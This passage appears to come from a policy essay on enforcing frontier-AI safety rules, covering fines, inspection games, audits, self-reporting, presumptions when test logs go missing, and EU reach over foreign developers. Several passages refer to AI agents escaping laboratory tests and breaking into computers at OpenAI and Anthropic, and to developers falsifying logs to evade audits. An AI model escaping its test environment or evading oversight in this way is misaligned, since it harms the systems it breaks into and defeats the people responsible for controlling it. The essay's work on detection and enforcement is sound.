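The state laws can therefore deter a profitable breach only if the developer also faces other losses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes such a loss, *L*, so the condition becomes *d* × (*F* + *L*) > *G*. In its example, based on India's data protection law, compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, the fine is 2.5 billion and reputational damage is 1 billion, so a 3% chance of being penalised is enough to deter a breach. It concludes that the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. That is roughly true in the EU as well, but in California the fine itself is too small. If exposure cost the developer $1 billion in lost business, break-even detection under SB 53 would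 be about 31%, and almost none of the deterrence would come from the fine.

The $1 billion figure is uncertain. Some corporate customers would leave a developer that lied about its safety tests, but others would stay if it had the best model. The developer's reputation also suffers only if the public finds out, and Illinois exempts incident reports and unredacted audit reports from its freedom of information law. There are good security reasons for the exemption, but it weakens reputational damage, which is probably the law's largest penalty.

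### Why inspections have to be random

The calculations above treat *d* as a fixed number that doesn't depend on anyone's plans, like the chance of rain. *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. But a regulator decides how often to inspect partly by guessing what developers will do, and developers guess how often the regulator will inspect.

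The inspection game is the standard model of this contest. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) give its general form in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*. The table applies it to the developer from the worked example, assuming that an inspection costs the regulator $5 million and always detects a breach if there is one, and that catching a breach is worth $50 million to the regulator. Each cell gives results in millions of dollars, with the developer's first.

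| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer breaches | −890, +45 | +310, 0 |
| Developer complies | 0, −5 | 0, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, the regulator inspects at random and the developer breaches at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing. Any fixed pair of choices is unstable. If the regulator always inspects, the developer complies, so each inspection wastes $5 million and the regulator stops. The developer then breaches, and the regulator starts inspecting again.

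If the regulator inspects with probability *q*, the developer gains 310 − 1,200*q* on average from a breach and nothing from compliance. The two are equal when *q* is about 26%, the break-even figure calculated earlier. If the developer breaches with probability *v*, the regulator gains 50*v* − 5 from an inspection, which is zero when *v* is 10%.

The developer's breach rate depends on the regulator's costs and rewards, not on the fine. Doubling the fine would let the regulator halve its inspection rate to 13%, but the developer would still breach 10% of the time. Real people do not seem to follow this prediction fully. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) summarises laboratory experiments in which heavier punishment reduced inspections, but offenders responded to it more than the theory predicts. Ishikawa and Fontanari get a similar result from simulated populations in which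 people copy whoever is doing better. Heavy penalties suppressed crime, as did penalties barely above the gain from crime, while those in between worked least well. When inspectors were extremely scarce, the size of the penalty stopped mattering. These simulations are weak evidence about AI, because a handful of developers is unlike a population of imitators.

The regulator can avoid the problem by committing to an inspection rate in advance, which Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call leadership. If a regulator credibly announces that it will inspect 30% of new models, the expected fine of $360 million exceeds the gain from violating the standard, so the developer does best to comply every time. The promise is hard to keep because, after two years of inspections that find nothing, a finance ministry will ask why it is paying for them. A statute could set the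 minimum rate, and developers could bear the cost, as in Illinois, where each large developer pays a share of the cost of administering the act. Choosing the models at random after developers have filed their records would also stop developers from tidying up only the files they expect inspectors to read.

Better inspections reduce both the inspection rate the regulator needs and the equilibrium breach rate. If an inspection finds only half of the breaches, the regulator has to inspect 52% of models to keep the developer indifferent between complying and breaching, and the equilibrium breach rate doubles to 20%. Under the American caps, though, the fine for a single violation is smaller than the gain, so a developer that cares only about the fine will breach at any inspection rate.

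### Adding up repeated audits

A regulator can have a high overall chance of detecting a breach by auditing repeatedly, even if each audit has only a modest chance. If one audit has a 30% chance of finding a breach, four independent audits have a 76% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.7^4). To reach the 26% in the worked example, each of four independent audits would need only about a 7% chance of finding the breach.

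Those figures assume that the audits are independent. If a developer has altered its access log and all four auditors check the signature time against that log, the fourth will probably miss what the first missed. Suppose that half of the developers that breach the rule alter their records convincingly, and that an audit finds 60% of the breaches in unaltered records and none in altered ones. A single audit still detects 30% of breaches overall, but four audits detect only 0.5 × (1 − 0.4^4), or 49%, and further audits cannot raise the figure above 50%.

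Changing the auditor helps if the previous one was careless or lenient, but a new auditor who reads the same false log learns nothing new. Using different evidence for each audit is more useful. One audit could check the log against the hashes the regulator received at the time, another could use staff interviews, and a third could compare the declared tests with machine records. The arithmetic also holds only if every audit covers the same breach. An annual audit of 2029's records will not show that the developer skipped a test in 2028.

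Because regulators deal with the same developers repeatedly, they can also take each developer's record into account. As Cason and Gangadharan (2006) note, many firms comply even though audits are rare and penalties low, which is hard to explain if a firm's conduct in one year doesn't affect how it is treated later. Economists have proposed models in which a firm's treatment depends on its past compliance. A regulator might inspect 20% of models from developers with a clean record and 60% from those with a recent breach. If a breach put a developer in the second group for three years, the extra inspections would add to the penalty without any change in the maximum fine. Cutting the lower rate to almost nothing would be a mistake, because a developer might then have a clean record only because it was rarely inspected.

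### Discounts for developers that report themselves

A developer usually learns of its own breach long before a regulator does. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that offering a lower penalty to violators who report themselves has two advantages. The regulator saves the cost of finding them, and they face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

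The fine for a reported breach should be lower than the fine a developer expects if it keeps quiet, but higher than its gain from the breach. If a breach gains a developer $310 million, and an unreported breach has a 30% chance of detection and a fine of $1.2 billion, a developer that keeps quiet expects to pay $360 million. A reporting fine of $340 million makes reporting cheaper, while the breach still loses money. A reporting fine of $100 million would attract just as many reports, but developers could then skip the tests, confess and keep $210 million.

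If the probability of detection falls to 10%, a developer that doesn't report a breach faces an expected fine of $120 million. Developers will report only if the fine for a reported breach is lower than that, but a fine that low leaves the breach profitable. Self-reporting can therefore make detection cheaper, but can't replace detection.

Discounts should be much larger for accidents. A developer gains little from a misconfigured test environment, so a fine can deter little besides carelessness. If outsiders have a 5% chance of discovering the accident, staying silent costs the developer an expected $60 million. Any larger fine for reporting would teach developers to keep quiet or check their logs less often. If the Commission fines OpenAI and Anthropic over their break-ins, it could state how much more it would have fined them had they not come forward.

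None of the penalty provisions in the table promises a discount for reporting. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of a breach and any commitments in a code of practice, which leaves the Commission room to publish a discount. The American laws give developers a rather weak incentive to report. If an incident would reveal that a developer had broken its own framework, reporting it in California exposes the developer to a fine of up to $1 million. Hiding it adds a second violation, for failing to report, which raises the maximum to $2 million if the state finds out. On the fines alone, hiding the incident therefore has a lower expected cost whenever the chance of detection is below 50%. In New York and Illinois the threshold would be 25%, if courts treat the failure to report as a later violation.

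Employees need their own incentive to report misconduct. Angelucci and Han observe that leniency for companies often protects the staff involved too, but that schemes for employees who report misconduct are rare. An engineer who helped skip a test may be the only witness, and may keep quiet for fear of a personal penalty even when the company would benefit from a report.

### Harms, people and mistakes outside the formula

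Making a breach unprofitable is not enough when the harm could be far larger than the gain. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes $1 billion in damage, but its maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A developer can also misjudge the odds, and no fine would undo the damage. For the worst risks, a regulator needs some power to stop a model before it is used or released, and losing access to a market can cost a developer much more than a fine.

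Fines also deter less when a company cannot pay them. A developer with $100 million in the bank would lose no more from a $1 billion fine than from a $100 million one. Because the EU's percentage is based on turnover, a laboratory that lives on investors' money and has no turnover faces a maximum fine of €15 million, even if an early release would help it raise billions. Regulators could require such a developer to hold insurance or pay a deposit before it trains a model.

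The person who decides to skip a test may not bear the fine. A manager can collect a bonus for an early release and leave the company's shareholders to pay two years later. The penalties in the table fall on developers, and none includes prison for individuals. Becker converts a prison term into money by adding lost earnings to the value the person places on freedom, and the total would be high for a well-paid executive. But criminal cases require stronger proof, which lowers *d*. The threat of prison might also deter careful people from taking the job of signing off the tests.

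A strict penalty can even make safety work worse. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when workers divide their effort among several tasks and their employer can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others. Under the cyber-test rule, a regulator can easily see dates, signatures and missing files, but not how hard the testers tried. If it fines every late form heavily, a developer may move its best engineers from attacking the model to documenting the attack. It is safer to combine modest fines for paperwork violations with occasional repeat tests that reveal poor effort.

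Honest developers also break rules by accident, and regulators sometimes accuse developers that have done nothing wrong. If *e* is the chance that a compliant developer has to pay the fine, compliance costs *e* × *F* on average, and the condition becomes (*d* − *e*) × *F* > *G*. With *e* at 5%, break-even detection in the worked example rises from 26% to 31%, and a compliant developer expects to lose $60 million per model, so it might reasonably leave that market.

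*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) finds that a regulator with uncertain evidence can drive out every non-compliant developer and keep every compliant one only if any random mixture of two non-compliant patterns of evidence also counts as non-compliant. The expected penalty for a mixture is a weighted average of the expected penalties for the two patterns, so if neither pattern is profitable, the mixture can't be either. A law that permits the mixture will therefore drive out a developer that complies with it.

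The EU reduces the risk to honest firms by fining only intentional or negligent breaches, but a developer could then argue that every breach was an innocent mistake. When an engineer connects a weak variant to company code for ten minutes, the regulator could impose a token fine if the developer reports the mistake within the five business days the rule allows. The regulator could treat a third such mistake in a year as negligence.

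## Deciding a case on incomplete evidence

### What an audit result proves

Suppose one developer in ten is breaking a rule, and an audit catches 80% of breaches but wrongly flags 5% of compliant developers. In 1,000 such audits, 100 developers are in breach and the auditors flag 80 of them. The other 900 comply, and the auditors flag 45 of those. So 80 of the 125 flags, or 64%, are correct. Of the 875 clean reports, 20 are wrong, so a developer with a clean report still has about a 2% chance of being in breach.

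The answer depends heavily on how common breaches are, which nobody knows for frontier AI.

| Developers in breach | Chance of a breach after a flag | Chance of a breach after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 25% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 2.3% |
| 1 in 3 | 89% | 9.5% |

Courts rarely attach numbers to standards of proof, but "more likely than not" means above 50%, and lawyers often put "clear and convincing" at around 75%. A 64% chance meets only the lower standard. If a regulator fined every flagged developer, more than a third of those fined would have done nothing wrong. A court would also object that the one-in-ten figure describes other developers and is no evidence against this one.

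A second flag helps a lot if the second audit uses different evidence. A breaching developer is 16 times as likely to be flagged as a compliant one (80% against 5%), so each independent flag multiplies the odds of a breach by 16. Two such flags raise the chance of a breach from 10% to about 97%. A regulator should therefore treat the first flag as a reason to investigate further, and base its case on the records it then finds.

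How sure it needs to be also depends on what it wants to do. Asking for a log costs a compliant developer very little, so a slight suspicion is enough to justify asking. Holding back a model for four weeks costs the developer in the earlier example about $310 million. With a 64% chance of a breach, a hold is worth ordering if it would prevent more than about $174 million in expected harm from a model that is in breach (0.36 × 310 / 0.64). After a clean report, the same hold would have to prevent more than $13 billion in expected harm.

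### Penalising silence and interpreting gaps

A regulator that cannot prove the original breach may still be able to prove that the developer obstructed the investigation. The European Commission's text of Article 101 covers ignoring requests, giving misleading answers and refusing access to a model. The Commission must show intent or negligence, but it doesn't have to show what a withheld file contained. Christoph gives a lower maximum fine for these offences, 1% of turnover, but Article 101 sets the same 3% maximum for them as for breaking the substantive rules. The equal maximum is sensible because a lower one would let a developer save money by withholding an incriminating file.

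When a record is missing, the regulator can also infer that it would have hurt the developer's case. The strength of that inference depends on how often honest developers lose records. Suppose again that one developer in ten is in breach, and that 60% of those in breach can't produce the test log. If 5% of honest developers have lost theirs, a missing log raises the chance of a breach to 57%. If 20% have, it raises the chance to only 25%. A clear duty to keep records for five years makes honest developers less likely to lose them, so a missing record becomes stronger evidence of a breach.

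Courts are cautious about drawing inferences from missing records. American federal courts can presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive its opponent of them. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, on information requests, has no rule on the subject. The European Commission could still argue that a gap in the records is suspicious, but it would have to persuade the judges without a rule in the Act to rely on.

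### The American presumption of forced labour

Legislatures can go further and make the company prove its innocence. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which the United States has applied since June 2022, requires this for imports connected to Xinjiang, a region of western China. American law had banned imports made with forced labour since 1930, but customs officers needed evidence about particular producers and could not rely on auditors to supply it. In 2021, several US departments warned businesses that auditors in Xinjiang had reportedly been detained and threatened, and that workers under surveillance could not speak freely.

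The presumption applies to any product made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on a government list. There is no minimum share, so a shirt sewn in Vietnam falls under the law if any of its cotton came from Xinjiang. Customs can detain the shipment. The importer can then trace the supply chain with purchase orders, shipping papers and production records to show that the goods have no connection to the region or a listed company. Or it can accept the connection and seek an exception, which requires it to follow the government's guidance, answer every question fully, and prove by clear and convincing evidence that nobody used forced labour to make the goods. Customs must report each exception to Congress.

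By the summer of 2025, customs had stopped more than 16,000 shipments worth almost $3.7 billion and refused entry to more than half of them. Importers got the rest released mainly by showing that the law didn't cover the goods. Almost none seem to have been released under an exception, which is unsurprising because an exception requires evidence from a place where nobody can collect it. Although importers can legally rebut the presumption, it is therefore close to a ban in practice.

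These figures measure customs activity and don't show how many people stopped working under coercion. A manufacturer can also send its traceable goods to America and sell the rest elsewhere. Importers complain that they have to prove the absence of forced labor with documents held by suppliers several steps up the supply chain, some of whom fear trouble with the Chinese authorities if they help. Supporters of the law can reply that the old system gave the same impossible task to customs officers, who had even less access to those suppliers.

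The case for presuming that an AI developer has broken the rules because of its location is weaker where audits work. Auditors can interview engineers in San Francisco, for example. A presumption against a developer should therefore be based on something it did, such as refusing access or losing a log it had to keep, rather than its location.

### Default values in the European carbon levy

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism deals with missing evidence without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. It charges importers of goods such as steel, cement and aluminium for the greenhouse gases released in making those goods, so that foreign producers face a carbon cost similar to that of European producers. Since January 2026, an importer can declare the producer's actual emissions if an accredited verifier has confirmed them. Otherwise the importer uses a default value, which the Commission generally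 bases on the average for that product in the exporting country, plus a mark-up. Under rules adopted in December 2025, the mark-up for most goods is 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028.

The mark-up matters because producers know their own emissions and can choose whichever figure is lower. Suppose the average steel plant in a country emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and the carbon price is €80. Leaving aside the discounts that apply while the levy is phased in, the charges per tonne of steel would be:

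| | Actual emissions, verified | Default in 2026 | Default from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner plant (1.8 tonnes) | €144 | €176 | €208 |
| Dirtier plant (2.5 tonnes) | €200 | €176 | €208 |

A default set at the average benefits plants that are dirtier than average. The cleaner plant saves money by letting a verifier in, but in 2026 the dirtier plant saves €24 by not disclosing its emissions. Only the 30% mark-up removes that advantage.

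It is too early to say how well this works, because importers don't start buying certificates for their 2026 imports until February 2027. In 2025 the EU eased the burden on small firms by exempting importers that bring in less than 50 tonnes of most covered goods a year. The clearest figure so far is the Commission's estimate that this would free about 90% of importers while still covering 99% of the emissions.

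Exporting countries, including India, object that the levy is protectionist. It is also unfair to a clean plant that can't afford a verifier, because the plant pays a levy based on its neighbours' pollution. The plant at least has a realistic way to avoid this, since measuring emissions and hiring a verifier, though costly, is far easier than proving the absence of forced labour in Xinjiang.

### The EU's steps against a model developer

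The AI Act gives the Commission increasingly severe powers over model developers, each with its own condition, but no general presumption of guilt. Commissioner Virkkunen told ECO that the first step is always a request for information.

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the developer's answers to its questions are insufficient, but it must first consult the board of national representatives. Alerts from the scientific panel can also prompt an evaluation. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

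The next step is to request measures. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds: steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, mitigation of a systemic risk, and restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model. Articles 53 and 54 contain duties that apply to general-purpose models broadly, such as documentation, but the duty to test for and reduce systemic risks is in Article 55, which the list omits. To demand better safety testing, the Commission would probably have to rely on the mitigation power, which applies only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Restriction and withdrawal need only be necessary and appropriate, so on paper the most drastic measure has a looser test than a milder one. A court would probably still expect strong reasons for it.

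In urgent cases the European Commission can act on much less evidence. Its procedural regulation of July 2026 allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before proceedings open. These measures require a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning evidence that would establish a breach if nobody answered it. The Commission based the regulation on two articles of the Act that authorise detailed rules for evaluations and fining procedures. Neither mentions interim bans, so a developer whose launch was blocked could argue in court that the Commission lacked the power to block it.

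Developers have the fullest rights of defence when they face a fine. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The developer can see the documents behind the findings, with other people's secrets blacked out, and named outside lawyers and experts can normally read the whole file. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* also lists Article 94, which draws on EU product law to give developers the right to reasons for a decision and, except in urgent cases, to a hearing before it is made.

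Neither the Act nor the regulation specifies how sure the Commission must be before it fines a developer. The regulation gives the Commission five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each information request restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Commission can also ignore evidence that arrives after its deadline for a reply, so a developer that finds a missing log a month late may not be able to use it.

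A case can also end without any finding. If a developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle investigations this way. It suits incomplete evidence well, because the Commission can obtain a duty that it can check from now on without resolving what happened earlier. The Commission can reopen the proceedings if the developer breaks the commitments or if it closed the case on misleading information. However, nobody establishes whether the earlier conduct was illegal, so other developers learn little about the law. The commitments also need to be specific, because the Commission could check a promise to review every outgoing connection within 24 hours of a test much more easily than a promise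 to "strengthen our monitoring".

As of 4 December 2026, the Commission had made no publicly known formal finding against a model developer. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic. The advocacy groups whose open letter Uuk describes want the Commission to use every enforcement step, up to fines and removal from the market.

A first case would have to settle whether the Act applies to models that escape from a test, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also questions. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the break-ins as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. An escape is good evidence of such a failure, because a sound assessment should have considered the possibility. It isn't conclusive, since a developer can assess a risk properly and still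 be unlucky. The Commission would therefore want to see the assessment itself and when it was made.

### What signing the code changes

Signing the EU code of practice changes how a developer shows that it complies, but not its legal duties. The Commission checks a signatory mainly against the code's measures. Christoph reports that the Commission has said it will trust signatories more, while other developers can expect more requests and will have to give more detail. The Commission also considers commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

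Signing the code gives a developer no immunity and creates no presumption that it has complied. Only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, can create that presumption. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a developer that meets the standard counts as complying with the duties it covers unless the regulator shows otherwise. Under the Act, developers can use the code to demonstrate compliance until a standard for these models exists. So if the Commission doubts that a signatory's cyber test was adequate, the signatory has to defend the test and can't rely on having signed. A signatory that departed from the code could still argue that it met Article 55 in another way, although its promise to follow the code would be awkward evidence against it.

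Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It must still meet all of the Act's requirements and show that its own methods are adequate, for example by comparing them with the code measure by measure. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it is in the same position as OpenAI on cyber testing and as Meta on transparency and copyright. Mätzler reports that in its first requests, the AI Office expected developers either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters another way.

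Staying out of the code could make a breach harder to prove. The Commission can fault a signatory for sending four random samples when the code requires five. Meta didn't sign, so the Commission would have to show that Meta's whole approach fell short of Article 55, and experts could disagree about that for years. The extra information requests are meant to offset this advantage, but they will do so only if the AI Office has enough people to read the answers.

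### When the cyber-test record is missing

Suppose a regulator enforcing the cyber-test rule asks in October for the log of a test that a developer says it ran in March. The developer replies that a storage fault destroyed the log. The missing record is itself a breach of the rule, so the regulator can prove a breach immediately, but it still doesn't know whether anyone tested the model before staff gave it tools.

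The daily hashes would narrow this down. If the regulator received hashes throughout March, the log existed and the developer lost it later. If the hashes stopped for those four weeks, the developer should have noticed at the time, and its explanation of a recent storage fault is less credible.

If the fine were $10 million for a missing log and $1.2 billion for an untested model, a developer that had skipped the test would gain by deleting the log. When a log is missing, the rule should therefore presume that no test took place and impose the full penalty, unless the developer shows that one probably did. The developer could use computing bills for the test machines, messages between the testers, or a statement from an outside evaluator who took part. This standard is lower than the clear and convincing proof required by the forced-labour law, because honest developers need to be able to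 meet it.

Meanwhile, a default value works better than an accusation for deciding what happens to the model. The regulator assumes the model has dangerous cyber capability, and the developer applies the matching safeguards until it has completed a new 20-day test. A developer with a harmless model then has a reason to test quickly. But a developer that expects its model to fail would face those safeguards anyway and might prefer never to test, just as the dirtier steel plant prefers the average. The default safeguards should therefore be somewhat stricter than those for a model that has failed the test, perhaps with no access to company code.

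The regulator could also accept a commitment to run the next three tests with an outside evaluator in the room. This would be reasonable for a first case with a plausible explanation, but much too lenient for a second lost log within a year.

The EU could do only part of this today. The Commission could fine a company for an incomplete answer, evaluate the model and argue that the gap is suspicious, but the Commission itself would have to prove that the test was missing. If the company had never released the model externally, the Commission might not be entitled to the log.

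### The case against shifting the burden

European courts sometimes accept presumptions against a defendant, although lawyers will object that a company is innocent until proven guilty, especially when the fine could exceed a billion dollars. In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights accepted presumptions even in criminal cases if they stay within reasonable limits and leave room for a defence. In competition cases, the EU's Court of Justice lets the Commission presume that a parent company controls a wholly owned subsidiary and fine the parent for the subsidiary's conduct. The parent can rebut this presumption by proving that the subsidiary acted independently, but parents rarely succeed. A presumption about a missing test would be easier to defend if the developer had a realistic way to rebut it and the law had specified in advance which record to keep.

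A more practical worry is that the presumption penalizes poor record-keeping. A careful team with a messy archive could lose its case, while a cynical team with perfect records wins. This risk grows with the number of records the rule requires, so the presumption should apply only when one of a very few documents is missing, perhaps just the test log, the access log or the signature. Any other gap can lead to a question and a short period to fix it. Someone still has to repeat some of the cynical team's tests, because no choice of documents will catch it.

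To rebut a presumption, a developer may also have to reveal the information it most needs to protect. The best proof that a cyber test took place is a transcript of the model breaking into something. Under the EU's procedural regulation, the Commission can treat a document as non-confidential if the developer doesn't justify its claim of secrecy when asked, which stops developers from claiming that everything is secret. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the other side's outside lawyers, but the test is whether disclosure would harm whoever submitted it, and a transcript that would help someone hack a hospital mostly harms other people. The Commission can require the lawyers to read such a file on its own premises, and probably should by default.

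Large developers can afford compliance departments, so burden-shifting may also protect them from smaller rivals. This objection is fairly weak for the cyber-test rule, since SB 53's revenue threshold excludes small companies. It is stronger in the EU, where the computing threshold could eventually cover laboratories with a few dozen staff. A regulator could help such laboratories by supplying free logging software that automatically creates the three required records. A laboratory could then easily prove that it had run its tests, though it would need to explain why if it had switched the software off.

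## Reaching a developer based in another country

Fines and presumptions influence a developer only if it has something to lose in the regulator's territory. For a foreign developer, that is usually its sales there, and sometimes its offices, staff and bank accounts.

### Sales, representatives and assets

A regulator has its broadest claim over a foreign developer when the developer sells into its market. Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established. This includes developers who give the model away, because the definition in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* covers any commercial supply, "whether in return for payment or free of charge".

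If a developer ignores its duties, the Commission can call for the model's withdrawal and fine the developer if it refuses. But when the developer has no presence in Europe, someone else has to withdraw the model. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Regulators can turn to app stores and cloud companies in such cases because those companies have far more to lose in Europe than a developer like DeepSeek does.

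A mandatory representative gives the regulator someone local to deal with. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative in writing before it places a model on the market. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office can then address the representative instead of the developer. A representative with reason to think the developer is breaking its obligations must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why.

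The representative must also keep a copy of the model's technical documentation for ten years. Because that copy is in Europe, the host country cannot easily stop the AI Office from getting it. The documentation describes how the developer evaluated the model, but the developer keeps the access logs that would prove a breach of the cyber-test rule.

Representatives have the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat. The developer chooses and pays its representative, which loses a client if it reports a breach. The Act's fines for model providers also fall on the developer, not the representative. If a developer appoints nobody, it breaks Article 54, but the Commission then has no one in Europe to pursue.

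South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies without a Korean office to appoint a domestic agent. The maximum fine for not doing so is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), probably less than the agent would cost.

Whether a regulator can collect a fine from a foreign developer depends on where the developer keeps its assets. National courts in the EU enforce the Commission's fines, so officials could seize a developer's bank account in Dublin or the money its European customers owe it. American courts generally refuse to collect another country's penalties, so a fine can achieve little against a developer whose assets are all in the United States. In 2022, France, Italy and Greece each imposed a €20 million fine on Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company with no European office. When the Netherlands fined it another €30.5 million in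 2024, the Dutch regulator remarked that the earlier fines did not seem to have changed the company's conduct.

A fine based on worldwide turnover can exceed a developer's annual profit in the regulator's market. The developer in the earlier example has a turnover of $40 billion and faces a maximum fine of $1.2 billion. If a fifth of its sales are in Europe and half of that revenue is profit, it earns $4 billion a year there and will pay the fine to stay. If only 1% of its sales were in Europe, at the same profit margin, it would earn $200 million a year there and need six years to recover the fine. It might reasonably leave, and if it kept no assets in Europe, the Commission would struggle to collect anything.

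### Where the EU's reach ends

The EU AI Act mostly does not cover models that never leave the company. The definition in Springlex's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. However, Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Virkkunen says the Act covers a model's whole life cycle. The two positions are compatible if the duties cover the early stages of a model that the developer later sells.

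The Commission could also argue from the Act's introductory text, which exempts a developer's own model when it is used purely for internal processes that are "not essential for providing a product or a service to third parties" and people's rights are not affected. An in-house agent that writes most of the code for a public chatbot could well be essential. The argument is untested, and a developer would reply that the research exclusion settles the matter.

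Open weights pose the opposite problem, because the model is on the market but nobody can recall it. Arab 48 notes that an open licence does not by itself exempt a developer, and that the exemptions for open-source models do not cover those with systemic risk. The developer and European hosting companies can take down the files they host, but copies on private machines will keep working. For such a model, a rule that requires testing before publication is much more useful than a power of recall. Publication does, however, let the regulator test the weights without asking the developer for anything.

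Other companies can bring a model to Europe without its developer's involvement. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU market and another company builds the model into a product for that market anyway, that company becomes responsible as the model's provider. It must then account for tests it did not run and whose records it has never seen. In practice, it will have to either persuade the developer to share those records or stop using the model.

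This is one reason Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, consider local deployers (businesses that build on existing models) easier to regulate than foreign developers. A government can penalise local deployers without another country's help. But Hacker and colleagues concede that deployers cannot mitigate every risk, and a hospital's chatbot supplier can't stop an agent from escaping a laboratory in California.

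A developer that does not offer its product anywhere in Europe has no obligations to the AI Office. Its AI agents could still break into European computers, and Europe would then have to rely on ordinary criminal and civil law.

The host country may also forbid a developer to cooperate. China's Data Security Law of 2021 prohibits organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. Such a law doesn't necessarily excuse a company in a foreign court. In a 1987 case about a French aircraft maker, the US Supreme Court held that American courts could order a company to produce evidence even if a French law prohibited it. A company in this position has to break one country's law, and most companies will obey the government that can arrest their staff.

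The United States has no equivalent general prohibition, but it has discouraged compliance. In August 2025, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission warned American technology companies that weakening Americans' privacy or security to satisfy foreign laws might be illegal. The US government can also retaliate with trade measures.

### American and Chinese developers under the cyber-test rule

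The Commission's requests of August 2026 are the first practical test of how differently the two groups respond. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Virkkunen later said about ten companies with the most advanced models received the questions on safety, and about 20 received those on copyright. She did not specify which set the Chinese recipients got. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

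It is also unclear whether the Chinese companies answered. Arab 48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, which would have to include some Chinese ones. Virkkunen told ECO in November that companies had answered the first requests, but the examples she discussed were American. Any Chinese companies that did reply may not have provided logs.

The table assumes the EU has adopted the cyber-test rule. It compares an American developer that sells widely in Europe with a Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights and earns little in Europe.

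| Part of the rule | American developer | Chinese laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model before its European release | Enforceable through record requests, the AI Office's own tests and fines | The AI Office can test the published weights but may never see the original results |
| Signing off before staff give that model tools | Partly enforceable, because the AI Office can demand logs but can't inspect the premises | Enforceable only if the laboratory cooperates and Beijing allows it |
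| Testing a model that stays in-house | Hardly enforceable unless the model escapes and affects Europe | Not enforceable |
| Keeping records for five years | Enforceable for models on the European market | Mostly limited to the documents that a European representative holds |
| Holding back an untested model | Enforceable in Europe only | The EU can restrict a hosted service but not copies of the weights |

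A developer's nationality matters less than where it does business. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has staff, offices and advertising revenue in Europe, so European regulators could fine it more easily than a small American laboratory with no European customers. But its logs in China would still be harder to obtain.

### Whether Europe's rules spread

A regulator wouldn't need to reach foreign laboratories if they chose to follow its rules everywhere. Companies that must meet EU rules to sell in Europe sometimes apply them worldwide because running two systems costs more. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. She argues that it requires a large market with capable regulators and strict rules. The rules must also target something that can't easily move elsewhere, such as consumers, and dividing production between markets must be impractical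 or expensive.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied this argument to the draft AI Act. They expected parts of it to spread through companies' own choices and through other governments copying the text. They thought spread through companies' choices was especially likely for large American technology companies whose products the Act classes as high-risk.

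For frontier models, the EU clearly meets the conditions about market size and strict rules, and European customers can't easily move to escape the rules. Its regulatory capacity is doubtful because the AI Office has so few staff. The last condition holds for only part of the cyber-test rule. A developer that tests a model for Europe learns the same facts about the model it sells in America, so it has no reason to run a second, worse test. But it can easily stagger the release, selling the model in America immediately and in Europe four weeks later. The testing would then spread without the requirement to wait for the results, and for a dangerous model the wait matters more than the testing.

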